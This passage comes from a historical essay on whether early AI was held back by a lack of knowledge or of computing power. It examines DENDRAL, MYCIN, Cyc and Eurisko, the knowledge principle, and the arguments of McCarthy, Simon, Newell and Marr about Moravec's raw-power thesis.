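In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) stated this as a lesson for the whole field. He wrote that a program's problem-solving power comes primarily from the specialist's knowledge it uses, and "only very secondarily" from the generality and power of its inference method. Programs "must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". Most of this knowledge consists of good guesses and good practice, which textbooks do not contain. Experts cannot simply recite it, because they know more than they are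 aware of knowing. Somebody has to draw it out of them by working through many specific cases, and Feigenbaum called this person a *knowledge engineer*.

### How much knowledge a program needs

Lenat and Feigenbaum stated the lesson as the knowledge principle. They wrote that a system performs a demanding task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They proposed three thresholds that a program crosses as its knowledge of a task grows. At the *well-formedness threshold*, it has just enough knowledge to state the problem. At the *competence threshold*, it performs like an ordinary practitioner, and up to this level each added piece of knowledge is more useful than the last. At the *total expert threshold*, it also handles almost all the rare cases, and further additions improve its performance little.

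According to Lenat and Feigenbaum, many useful tasks are so narrow that 50 to 1,000 rules are enough for competence, and the same number again takes a program much of the way to total expertise. These figures made the approach appealing because a small team could write a few hundred rules in a year or two, and a 1970s computer could store and apply them. But Lenat and Feigenbaum gave no measured curve of performance against knowledge for any single program, so their claim that returns rise below the competence threshold was a generalisation from their experience.

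They went further with their "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis, which holds that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated, undiscovered control structure (the part of a program that determines which step it takes next). They argued that the field already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and that a strategy for choosing among them is itself knowledge, which a standard program can store and apply like any other knowledge.

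This hypothesis made the principle harder to test. In 1977 Feigenbaum had contrasted knowledge with methods, so a program that succeeded through a better method would have been evidence against him. The 1987 definition counts methods, representations and heuristics about a subject as knowledge, and the new hypothesis adds control strategies. Almost any improvement to a program therefore confirms the principle, unless it comes from speed or memory alone. Hardware is one of the few rival explanations the principle still excludes, so evidence for the principle bears on Moravec's argument only if it also counts against the hardware explanation.

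### From 43 million structures to one

Lenat and Feigenbaum's main example was a DENDRAL problem about an amine with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N. They listed how many candidate structures remained as the program used each additional source of information. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts. The share of the total is on a logarithmic scale, so two successive tenfold reductions count equally.

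| Source of information | Candidates left | Reduced by a factor of | Share of total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | – | – |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom can form) | 14,715,814 | 2.9 | 6% |
| Heuristics for the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 | 11.5 | 14% |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 | 1% |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 | 1,074,648 | 79% |

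They remarked that a machine with 43 million processors, which could perhaps be built by 1995, would speed up a blind search by the same factor. But in 1965 researchers could already talk to the chemists who routinely solved such problems and write down the knowledge that let them avoid searching.

The last step accounts for most of the effect, and it adds data as well as rules. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) is a separate laboratory measurement that shows, among other things, how many methyl groups (a carbon atom with three hydrogen atoms attached) a molecule contains. In 1977 Feigenbaum had accurately described the step as the addition of "another source of data and knowledge".

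The molecular formula and the methyl count from NMR were enough to identify this molecule without a mass spectrum. Feigenbaum and colleagues list it in their results for 1971 as a nitrogen atom with two methyl groups and a straight chain of 18 carbon atoms. The NMR rules give the number of methyl groups attached to nitrogen and to carbon, which here are two and one. Nitrogen forms three bonds and the two methyl groups use two of them, so the other 18 carbon atoms must all be attached through the third. In a compound of this kind, every loose end of a carbon chain is a methyl group. Only one such end exists here, so the chain has no branches and only one structure is possible. The problem therefore did not require DENDRAL's heuristics for the mass spectrum, which had taken the program's builders years of work with expert chemists.

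Expert knowledge could not make up for missing measurements. Feigenbaum and colleagues wrote that human experts given only the mass spectrum had as much difficulty as the program, or perhaps more. *Applications of artificial intelligence for chemical inference* (1973) also suggests that measurements mattered. It describes a related program that used the molecular formula and a form of nuclear magnetic resonance that detects carbon atoms to identify the structures of amines accurately, even when many millions of structures were possible.

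The mass-spectrum rules did much better on other molecules. Buchs, Delfino and colleagues tested DENDRAL on 91 amine spectra in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Low-Resolution Mass Spectra*, and the program's final list always included the right structure. For one amine with 18 carbon atoms, the mass-spectrum rules reduced 2,156,010 candidates to 240, a factor of about 9,000, and NMR data then reduced those to one. This is a better example of the power of expert knowledge than the one Lenat and Feigenbaum chose, because most of the reduction came from rules that few non-specialists could have supplied.

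Data and knowledge cannot be separated exactly, since a spectrum and the rules for reading it are each useless without the other. The comparison with 43 million processors has a different fault, which is that a machine examining every candidate at once would still need the NMR spectrum and some theory of spectra to identify the right one. Given only the mass spectrum, it would finish quickly but still have about a million structures left. Speed and knowledge can be compared fairly only when both machines have the same data and the same chemistry. The specialised rules then save the work of generating candidates that a later test would reject. Feigenbaum and colleagues described their own progress as converting general theory, which tested finished structures, into "cookbook recipes" that prevented most of the structures from arising. By their estimate, this conversion reduced the work by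 a factor of up to 30,000, which is a fairer figure than 43 million to set against faster hardware.

### Simple inference engines with many rules

MYCIN gave the approach its standard form. Edward Shortliffe wrote it at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on blood infections, and the project team later extended it to meningitis. Under one of its rules, if bacteria from the blood are rod-shaped and do not hold a standard laboratory stain, and the patient has weakened defences, then the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, with a certainty of 0.6 on a scale up to 1.

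The inference engine uses *backward chaining*. It starts from a question, such as which organism is responsible, finds every rule whose conclusion would help to answer it, and checks the conditions of those rules. If a condition is unknown and the physician cannot supply it, the engine looks for rules that would establish it and checks their conditions in the same way. A simple formula combines the certainties. Lenat and Feigenbaum described the procedure as exhaustive and partly improvised.

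John McDermott wrote R1 for DEC to work out how the components of an ordered computer should fit together, and DEC had been using and extending it since 1981. R1 reasons in the opposite direction, but its method, *forward chaining*, is just as simple. It starts from the known facts, applies any rule whose conditions they meet, adds the result to the facts and repeats. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that the power of such systems lay in their rules, because their reasoning components were weak.

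A lung-disease program called PUFF came closest to a controlled test of this conclusion. Its builders replaced MYCIN's rules about infections with 55 rules obtained from a lung specialist with the help of 100 cases. On 150 further cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with expert interpretations about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the builders defined a match. The work took less than 50 hours of discussion with the specialist and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. Since the inference engine was unchanged, the new competence must have come from the new rules. But the engine had to be adequate for both subjects, and the test did not cover tasks for which simple chaining would fail.

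### The blinded test of MYCIN

An early evaluation of MYCIN had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) designed a better one, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The human participants could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatments the patients had actually received formed a tenth set of prescriptions.

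Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format. The specialists did not know who had written each prescription or that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases that missed a treatable organism |
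|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

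MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The differences among the prescribers as a group were statistically significant, but with only ten cases it is safest to conclude that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the Stanford specialists. Everyone's scores were low because the judges disagreed with one another. In one of MYCIN's three failures, for example, four of the eight judges had prescribed the same drug as the program. Like the county hospital's physicians, MYCIN never missed a treatable organism, but it used fewer drugs. The physicians had given two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

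Yu and colleagues attributed the result mainly to the knowledge base, which covered meningitis more fully than most physicians could and included treatments too recent for any textbook. The student's score fits Feigenbaum's claim that expertise is not in the books, although one student is weak evidence. They also credited the program with being systematic, since a rare disease stayed in it once someone had entered it, and it checked every risk factor every time. That advantage comes partly from computing power, because a machine can run through all its rules for each patient, which a busy physician doesn't have time to do.

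The program reached this level on 1970s hardware, so lack of computing power was not the obstacle on this narrow task, which takes people years of training. A faster machine would not have improved MYCIN's advice, because the engine already followed every relevant rule to the end.

### Eurisko's thousands of hours

Eurisko offered a different kind of evidence, since it was supposed to acquire knowledge by itself. It grew out of AM, a program Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics for forming new concepts and judging whether they were interesting. It began with the elements of set theory and arrived at addition, multiplication (by four separate routes), prime numbers, and the conjecture that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. Both programs' discoveries eventually dried up, and Lenat and Feigenbaum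 judged that Eurisko was short of knowledge, not processor time.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that both programs had enough methods but too little knowledge, and compared them to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees to start a large fire. A learner connects new things to what it already knows, so a program that starts with very little knowledge will learn slowly however long it runs. Their conclusion is more credible because they had hoped to find a different limit, the need to learn new representations.

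But several thousand hours was a small amount of computing by Moravec's standard. At 1 MIPS, a typical speed for an AI researcher's machine, 3,000 hours is about 11 trillion instructions. In the 1970s Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about a trillion operations per second. By that estimate, Eurisko's total running time was equivalent to about 11 seconds of human thought. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves observed that people spend most of the 200,000 hours between birth and the age of 21 gathering experience. Their partial answer was that evolution supplies a newborn with a brain already well suited to learning about the world. Eurisko showed that more hours on the computers of the 1980s would not have made a program with so little knowledge succeed, but it left open what a million times as much computing would have done, especially for a program that learned from large amounts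 of experience instead of a few hundred heuristics.

### Brittleness and the cost of extracting knowledge

Expert systems failed badly outside their subjects, as their builders acknowledged. DENDRAL was an expert on a few chemical families but, as Feigenbaum and colleagues put it, a novice "or worse" on most of chemistry. Lenat and Feigenbaum called this *brittleness*. They suggested that a program for diagnosing skin diseases, given a rusty ten-year-old car, might conclude from the reddish spots that it had measles. In another of their examples, somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would see that the machine can still take large parts, but that small ones might fall through the hole. A factory scheduling program could not infer this, because its builders had described the machine only in the detail that scheduling normally requires.

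They replied that people are brittle too, but that a person's competence covers far more ground and declines more gradually at its limits. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on ordinary experience with electrical devices, and finally on switching it off and on or hitting it. An expert system has nothing comparable to fall back on when its rules don't apply.

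Knowledge was also hard to obtain. By 1977 Feigenbaum was calling its acquisition the bottleneck in building applications. PUFF had been quick to build, but it reused an existing inference engine and covered only one group of tests in one laboratory. Stanford researchers responded with programs to help acquire knowledge. TEIRESIAS let a physician who disagreed with MYCIN trace the reasoning back to the faulty rule and correct it in something close to English. Meta-DENDRAL took spectra from known molecules and searched for rules that would explain them. It reproduced rules that the project had earlier obtained from its chemists. It also found new rules, which experts judged excellent, for one family of ring-shaped molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out.

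Meta-DENDRAL complicates the contrast between knowledge and computing power because it obtained knowledge by search, using processor time instead of an expert's time. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that people often regard knowledge as "Compiled Search", the stored result of work that a person or machine has already done. They took this as a reason to store the results rather than repeat the work. Moravec could have drawn the opposite conclusion, that a fast enough machine could do much of the original work itself.

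### What Cyc was meant to supply

Lenat's answer to both brittleness and cost was Cyc, a project he had begun at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Texas. Its goal was to write down what Lenat and Feigenbaum called *consensus reality*, the many facts that every adult knows and nobody bothers to state, such as that water flows downhill and that living things get diseases.

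Lenat's team went through an encyclopaedia sentence by sentence, looking mainly for facts its writers had taken for granted. For instance, a writer who says that people burn coke to turn ore into metal expects readers to realise that coke and ore are both worth less than metal. The team would enter that fact and then generalise it to say that the products of a commercial process are worth more than its inputs. They also asked what a reader would assume had happened between one sentence and the next.

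Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that common knowledge would cure brittleness in two ways, an idea they called the *breadth hypothesis*. A program that ran out of specific rules could fall back on increasingly general ones, or it could draw an analogy with a distant subject. They also expected common knowledge to let separate expert systems work together. Earlier attempts to join such systems had failed because each system's builders had simplified time, belief and physical objects in their own way.

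The case for Cyc depended on the size of the job. Lenat and Feigenbaum put it at under a million *frames*, structured entries that each describe one concept. They arrived at this figure by three routes:

- Cyc's own plan assumed 30,000 encyclopaedia articles with 30 frames for each, or 900,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words, with one frame per word for each of a few languages.
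- Minsky had suggested that people store about four lasting memories an hour, which over 200,000 hours of growing up makes 800,000.

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the work to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. At 2,000 working hours a year, that allows 24 minutes and $50 per frame. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they counted different things (encyclopaedia articles, words and memories), and nobody knew how many frames each would require. Lenat and Feigenbaum disregarded much larger estimates based on neuron and synapse counts, because nobody knew how the brain stores memories.

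Cyc was also supposed to make knowledge easier to acquire eventually. People would enter a large initial stock of knowledge by hand, because programs that knew so little could not learn efficiently. After about ten years the system would understand enough to learn mainly by reading, and after another ten it would reach the limits of human knowledge and have to make discoveries of its own. Lenat and Feigenbaum called the evidence overwhelming for the knowledge principle and strong for the breadth hypothesis, but only moderate for this plan and suggestive for completing it by the end of the century.

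The plan for Cyc was likely to increase the demand for computing power. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of entries. At 1 MIPS, even one instruction per pair would take more than eleven days. They proposed to let the system make large searches for distant analogies at first, then add knowledge to shorten those searches once they could see how people avoided them. Lighthill had warned in 1972 that the number of combinations would grow with the size of a knowledge base, and Cyc was the first AI project large enough to seriously test this.

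### Experiments that left the computer unchanged

The studies behind the knowledge principle did not test the effect of computing speed. DENDRAL's builders added sources of information one at a time, and PUFF's exchanged one set of rules for another, but neither group kept the knowledge fixed and compared a slow machine with one a hundred or a thousand times faster. Their results show that knowledge mattered a great deal at the speeds then available, but not how much a faster machine would have helped or whether it would have made other kinds of program possible.

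Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that hardware gains only a constant factor, while knowledge can reduce the exponent. Feigenbaum had earlier given a practical example, SU/X, which tracked objects from the signals they gave off in an application whose details were classified. SU/X used its current model of the situation to predict which signals should come next, and so avoided most of the low-level processing. Feigenbaum wrote that signal engineers without such expectations had to seek out the largest "number-cruncher" they could find. SU/X reached expert level on a range of test problems, though with simulated signals. Feigenbaum reported no comparison with a conventional program on a large machine, so his example shows that knowledge could let a project do without a supercomputer, but doesn't show that it gave better results.

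The knowledge engineers did not consider their computers good enough either. Feigenbaum's list of the problems they faced in 1977 begins with "the lack of adequate and appropriate computer hardware", ahead of the shortages of software, trained people and money. In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) recalled running the first large version of the program over long-distance telephone lines to a computer in Santa Monica, with bills of $2,000 a month. One of Lederberg's motives had been to identify compounds on Mars, but NASA froze the design of its 1975 lander before any computer fit for space flight could run the program. Lindsay and colleagues, who included Feigenbaum and Lederberg, still held that specific knowledge is the main source of intelligence in people and machines. But they wrote that DENDRAL's success, at a time when general systems were failing, did not settle which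 approach was better. They added that the working conditions of the period had been enough to "swamp many well-conceived projects of realistic scope".

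## The argument that AI lacked ideas and representations, not speed

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought AI already had most of the reasoning methods it needed and mainly lacked facts and rules. Other leading researchers, including Minsky and McCarthy, thought it lacked more basic ideas. Nobody knew, for example, how to write down what a six-year-old understands about owning, breaking or hurrying in a form that a program could use. If such ideas were missing, a faster computer would speed up AI programs without making them adequate.

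### The power strategy and the knowledge strategy

Minsky led the MIT laboratory with the mathematician Seymour Papert. Their *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), republished as a book in 1974, distinguished two ways to improve a program that fails on hard problems. The *power strategy* is to increase computational power in a general way that helps regardless of what the program knows. The *knowledge strategy* is to find better ways to express, recognise and use particular kinds of knowledge. Minsky and Papert favoured the second, though they called the contrast a caricature of a trade-off that nobody yet knew how to discuss.

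Their "power" included new kinds of computers, such as parallel ones, and better general methods of deduction and search. Most of their evidence concerned the general methods. They had in mind theorem provers, which worked acceptably on a few well-chosen statements but ground to "an exponential stop" when given more.

By 1977 the knowledge strategy had become the standard view at MIT. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert described a paradigm shift after ten years in which programs that relied on uniform search or logic had proved hopelessly inefficient on complex problems. They acknowledged that AI needed some improvements in speed and memory, especially for vision and speech, but wrote that the "fundamental difficulties facing researchers in the field today are not limitations due to hardware". The difficulty, in their view, was how to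 represent large amounts of knowledge and still use individual facts effectively.

The ten years of experience supported the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Researchers had seen general methods fail on the computers they had, but they had not tried them on much faster ones. Because of the combinatorial explosion, they had good reason to expect little from faster computers in theorem proving, but less reason in other branches of AI.

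Both pairs of authors also argued from differences between people. Minsky and Papert suggested that a very intelligent person might differ from an average one in how he organises his knowledge, while his general thinking differs little from a child's. Goldstein and Papert cited the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whom they read as saying that a very young child already has the necessary biological "hardware" and that intelligence then develops because the child acquires knowledge.

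These comparisons cannot show whether a PDP-10 was fast enough, because everyone being compared has a human brain. If Moravec's estimate was right, even a young child has the computing power of a million PDP-10s. Knowledge could then explain the whole difference between a child and an adult, and a computer with the adult's knowledge could still be far too slow.

### Frames

Goldstein and Papert's main example of the work they wanted was the theory of *frames*, which Minsky had published in 1975. A frame is a stored description of a typical object or situation. (It is unrelated to the frame axioms of logical planning.) The upper part of a frame holds what is always true of the situation. The lower part has *slots* for the details of the particular case, and each slot can specify what may fill it. Many slots also have a *default*, a value that the program uses until it has information to the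 contrary.

A program can use a frame for tickling to interpret the sentence "John tickled the girl with the feather". The frame has slots for the person who tickles, the person tickled and the instrument, and it lists feathers as typical instruments. The program therefore concludes that John used the feather. If the sentence ends "with the funny nose", the nose does not fit the instrument slot, so the program treats it as part of the girl's description. Because the two sentences have the same grammar, the program needs knowledge about feathers and noses to interpret them differently.

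Frames can also cover whole situations. In a children's story that Eugene Charniak studied at MIT, Janet decides to buy Jack a top for his birthday. Penny objects that Jack already has a top and will make Janet take it back. "It" must mean the new top, although the top Penny has just mentioned is Jack's old one. A reader whose birthday frame includes the problem of duplicate presents understands this without a long chain of reasoning.

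Goldstein and Papert acknowledged that few programs yet used frames for whole situations, and that nobody had implemented the extension from verbs to nouns. This was good evidence that the field was short of ideas, because even a computer a million times faster could not have run programs that nobody had written.

Frames did, however, need a lot of memory. Goldstein and Papert preferred to store the particular case directly, which they said "places a heavy demand on memory", and defended this by pointing to the large capacity of human memory. The alternative was to store general rules, such as that a shop will exchange unused goods, and have the program work out the meaning of "it" from them. General rules take less space, but the program has to find the relevant ones in a very large stock. Moravec's argument concerned memory as well as speed. The full main memory of a PDP-10 had room for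 only about nine bits for each of the nearly one million frames that Lenat and Feigenbaum later planned for Cyc.

### Learning from four examples

Minsky and Papert's view of learning also made computing power seem less important. In what they called the numerical theory, a learner improves slightly on each of many trials, as some connections strengthen and others weaken. In the symbolic theory, which they preferred, each useful trial changes the structure of what the learner knows. In their example, a child learning to walk on stilts needs about fifteen minutes alone but only five if told to keep pulling the stilts up.

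Their model of such learning was a program by Patrick Winston, also at MIT, which learned what an arch is from four scenes of toy blocks:

1. The program sees an arch and stores a description of its blocks and the relations between them.
2. It sees the same blocks with the two supports touching, and learns that this is not an arch. It adds a rule that the supports must not touch.
3. It sees a structure in which the supports do not hold up the top block, and learns that this is not an arch either. It adds a rule that they must.
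4. It sees an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. It looks for the smallest class it knows that contains both shapes, and concludes that the top can be any prism.

A program that learns this much from four examples needs little computing time. But Winston's program already had the concepts of contact, support, brick, wedge and prism, and examples in a bad order could mislead it permanently. The program did not show how a machine could acquire its first concepts, or whether that would take four examples or millions. Minsky and Papert called their position extreme and said nobody really knew how much repetition learning requires. They still advised against making repetition the main focus of theory, which turned attention away from the kind of learning that would need the most computation.

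### McCarthy's reply to Moravec

The most direct exchange on raw power took place at Stanford. Moravec dated his essay 12 May 1976, and the file containing McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* is dated 29 May. McCarthy doubted the essay's conclusions. He saw no guarantee that existing ideas could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision".

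But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed. The three opinions are consistent. A machine can be fast enough in principle and still be poorly suited to discovering the right program. A much faster machine can speed up that discovery without being enough by itself.

Several of McCarthy's comments concerned Moravec's biology. He wanted evidence that octopuses and squid use their light displays to communicate, and he called the speculation about battles of wits between sperm whales and squid "far out". Moravec had written that modern man is probably not the most individually intelligent animal, and McCarthy answered that he probably is. McCarthy also thought that evolution had spent most of its two billion years at the lower levels, perhaps even on single-celled life before sex.

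Moravec had cited the near-universality of nerve nets in animals as evidence of their advantages. McCarthy called this fallacious if it was meant as an argument for building neural nets, though he allowed that he might have misunderstood the point. Evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can, so the way animals think need not be the best way for a machine. If so, the brain may do far more work than an engineer's design would need, and an estimate based on the brain could be much too high.

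McCarthy shared the essay's general optimism but rejected its claim that brute force solutions to most AI problems were already known. He ended by proposing a way to test that claim.

### The slow demonstration

McCarthy's test uses Moravec's own figures of about 1,000 operations per image and 160 seconds per operation on a KA10. Processing one million-pixel image completely should therefore take

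1,000 operations × 160 seconds per operation = 160,000 seconds,

or about 44 hours. McCarthy put the time on the newer KL10 at 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours. He pointed out that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. If the method was known, Moravec could show it working on one picture, slowly.

McCarthy even thought the figure was too high, and wanted a larger reduction for skipping parts of the picture than Moravec had allowed. Moravec's reduction, a factor of 16 after rounding, would already bring the KA10's time below three hours per image.

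The test works because a slow computer gives the same answers as a fast one if it runs the same program and has enough memory. Nobody could demonstrate human-level vision on a single picture at any speed, so either the method was unknown or it needed far more than 1,000 operations. The first explanation is more likely. Moravec's calculation gives the number of operations but does not specify them, and physiologists had described in detail only those nearest the retina, so nobody could have told a programmer what most of the thousand operations should be.

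Limited memory is only a partial objection, because a programmer could have processed a large picture in strips and kept the rest on disk. Moravec gave his figure of 160 seconds on the condition "if storage constraints permitted it". At eight bits per pixel, a single million-pixel image would have taken up about 85% of the PDP-10's full memory, leaving little room for the program or any results. But the disk on the Stanford KA10 could transfer 6.4 million bits per second, so reading one such image and writing another would have taken about two and a half seconds, compared with 160 seconds for the operation itself. Memory would have been a more serious limit for a method that compared each picture with a large store of earlier ones.

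The better reply is that a researcher has to run a program many times before it works. Moravec tested changes to his own vision program on tens of images. The following times assume 20 images per test and a computer with no other users:

| Computer | One image | One test | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| KA10 | 44 hours | 37 days | 10 years |
| KL10 | 9 hours | 7 days | 2 years |
| A million times faster than the KA10 | 0.16 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 5 minutes |

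Even with the reduction by a factor of 16, 100 tests on the KA10 would take more than seven months. McCarthy's remark about the computer time Moravec had already used can therefore support the opposing view, that AI lacked speed. That time would have processed only a few images, far too few to develop a method by trial and error.

McCarthy's test refutes the statement that brute force solutions were known, and therefore the sufficiency claim for vision as of 1976. This reply supports the bottleneck claim, because it explains how slow computers could have kept researchers from finding a solution. Moravec could have given up the sufficiency claim and kept the bottleneck claim, but he repeated the disputed sentence about known solutions in his revised essay of 1978. He did describe the shortage of computing power more narrowly there, saying that computers were too slow to match people "in those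 functions for which humans are specially wired".

McCarthy did not change his mind either, writing in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". In his slides for another late talk, he asked whether more of the same would produce human-level AI. He listed another factor of 1,000 in speed, more statements of the same kind in Cyc, and bigger neural nets, and answered no. Because he thought that adding facts in existing forms would also fail, his objection to raw power was not an argument for expert systems.

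McCarthy's reason, given in the 2007 article, was that when a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as people, its programmers do not understand the mechanisms required to do the task efficiently. This assumes that people use little computation. That is plausible for long division, where a person's working fits on a sheet of paper, but Moravec's estimate implies that people use a lot of computation to see.

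### Simon on researchers' imaginations

Herbert Simon thought that hardware had held back AI's practical applications but had done little to slow its conceptual growth, which "has been limited mainly by the imaginations of the researchers". He made this argument in a March 1985 lecture at two US naval colleges, published as *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, in which he asked why a field thirty years old had produced so few practical systems. The first reason he gave was the limited speed and memory of computers. Expert systems are large programs, he said, and were not realistic until megabyte memories became common and cheap. He also said that scepticism about whether machines could think had made it harder to raise money and attract the best students.

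Simon's example was a 1960 program with which Clarkson showed that a computer could choose investments much as a bank officer did. The principle was clear at once, but nobody could then have built a system for everyday use. Simon did not expect supercomputers or parallel machines to be critical for new concepts, except possibly for recognising sights and sounds. According to Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, he had made the same distinction two years earlier, telling a business club that cheaper computing had made many AI schemes "cost effective as distinguished from intellectually interesting" only in the previous five or ten years.

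BACON, a program that Simon wrote with three colleagues, fits this view well. Given the planets' distances from the sun and the times they take to orbit it, BACON found Kepler's third law, that the square of the time is proportional to the cube of the distance. Simon told Staples that this took 59 seconds. The program used a few rules of thumb, such as looking for quantities that rise together and for combinations that stay constant, and a faster computer would not have improved the result. But the task was much easier than Kepler's, because people had already chosen the two relevant quantities and supplied clean figures for them.

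Simon's evidence from chess was stronger. The best chess programs of the time examined a million or more lines of play before a move, while human masters, who played as well or better, seldom examined more than about 100. Simon attributed the difference to recognition. After looking at a position from a real game for ten seconds, a grandmaster can replace at least 23 of 25 pieces from memory, while a weaker player can replace only six or seven. If the pieces are placed at random, both replace about six. The grandmaster must therefore know familiar arrangements of pieces. Simon estimated that there were 50,000 or more of these, each with advice about what to do.

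The hardware of 1985 could store and match these patterns. At 1 MIPS, a program could spend 20 instructions on each of 50,000 patterns every second. At an assumed 200 bits per pattern, they would occupy 10 million bits, slightly more than the memory of a PDP-10 but little for a machine of the 1980s. The harder problem was finding out what the patterns were. However, Simon's figures count only the lines of play a grandmaster considers and leave out the computation behind recognising the patterns, so they do not show that a grandmaster's brain does little work.

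Simon also separated concepts from applications too sharply. He said that researchers test the hypothesis that computers can think by writing programs for tasks that require thought. A computer too small to run such a program therefore prevents a scientific test as well as a commercial product. Imagination may limit which hypotheses researchers propose, but they still need enough speed and memory to test them.

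### Symbols, knowledge and Marr's levels

Simon's view rested on the *physical symbol system hypothesis*, which he and Newell had put forward in 1976. A symbol here is any physical pattern that a system can compare with other patterns, whether it consists of ink, electric charge or neural activity. A physical symbol system can read and write symbols, build structures from them, store and compare those structures, and choose its next step based on the result. The hypothesis holds that being such a system is necessary and sufficient for the ability to think. Simon concluded that people can program computers to think and that human thought is symbolic processing.

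The hypothesis sets no minimum speed. An ordinary computer of the 1950s already met the definition of a symbol system, so the remaining task was to find the right programs. Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that a symbol system can be intelligent given a suitable program, whereas in Moravec's sufficiency claim it means that enough computing power makes the programs already known intelligent.

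Newell (1981) went further in separating intelligence from machinery in *The Knowledge Level*, his August 1980 address as first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, such as electrical circuits, logic and programs, and can work at one level while knowing little about those below. Newell proposed another level above programs, the *knowledge level*, at which an observer describes a system only by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows. The observer predicts the system's behaviour from a single principle, that if the system knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever the observer must attribute to the system for this prediction to work.

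A description at the knowledge level leaves out speed and storage. Newell put no limit on how much an agent knows, and he counted everything that follows from its knowledge as known. He acknowledged that this makes the level "radically incomplete". It correctly predicts that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures, but it wrongly implies that a person who has just read a new set of mathematical axioms already knows their consequences, which take time to work out. Because Newell had excluded speed by definition, his theory could not show that speed was unimportant.

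The address also gives good evidence of a shortage of ideas. Newell described a survey of researchers on knowledge representation that drew about 80 replies, many on behalf of whole projects. The respondents did not agree on any substantive question, and one called standard practice in the area "the scandal of AI". Newell did not think the situation was that bad, but he wanted the field to prioritize knowledge and representation.

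David Marr, who studied vision at MIT until his death in 1980, drew a related distinction. His book *Vision* (1982) separates three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what representation and procedure it uses, and what hardware carries out the procedure. A cash register, for instance, adds prices. It may represent them in decimal or binary digits, and it may use gears or transistors.

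Marr thought that vision research had neglected the first question. To judge depth from two images, a program must decide which point in one image matches which point in the other. Marr and Tomaso Poggio based their solution on two facts about the world: a point on a surface has only one position at a time, and surfaces are mostly smooth. A faster computer would not supply these facts. Like Moravec, Marr compared his subject to flight, but drew the opposite lesson. He wrote that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers, without knowing aerodynamics. Marr did, however, treat the three questions as partly dependent on each other, because the best procedure can depend on whether the hardware works in parallel.

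### From universality to the unimportance of speed

A result from the theory of computation made it easier to treat hardware as a detail. A *universal* computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Newell noted that symbol systems are universal computers under another description. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. Intelligence is the running of some program.
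2. Any universal computer can run that program, given enough time and memory.
3. The speed of a computer therefore does not determine whether it can be intelligent.
4. Speed is therefore a secondary matter for AI research.

The third statement follows from the first two only if time does not matter, and for many tasks it does. Suppose the program needs as much computation as Moravec attributed to the brain, and runs on a computer that is a million times too slow. The computer would need more than eleven days to match one second of human thought, and 19 years to complete its side of a ten-minute conversation. It could eventually complete a proof but could not drive a vehicle. Goldstein and Papert themselves required a program to understand language "in reasonable computational times".

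The fourth statement does not follow from the third, because it concerns how people find the program, and universality has no bearing on that. Universality makes most differences between computers irrelevant and leaves speed and memory as the ones that matter. It is a good argument against waiting for a new kind of machine, but not against wanting a faster ordinary one.

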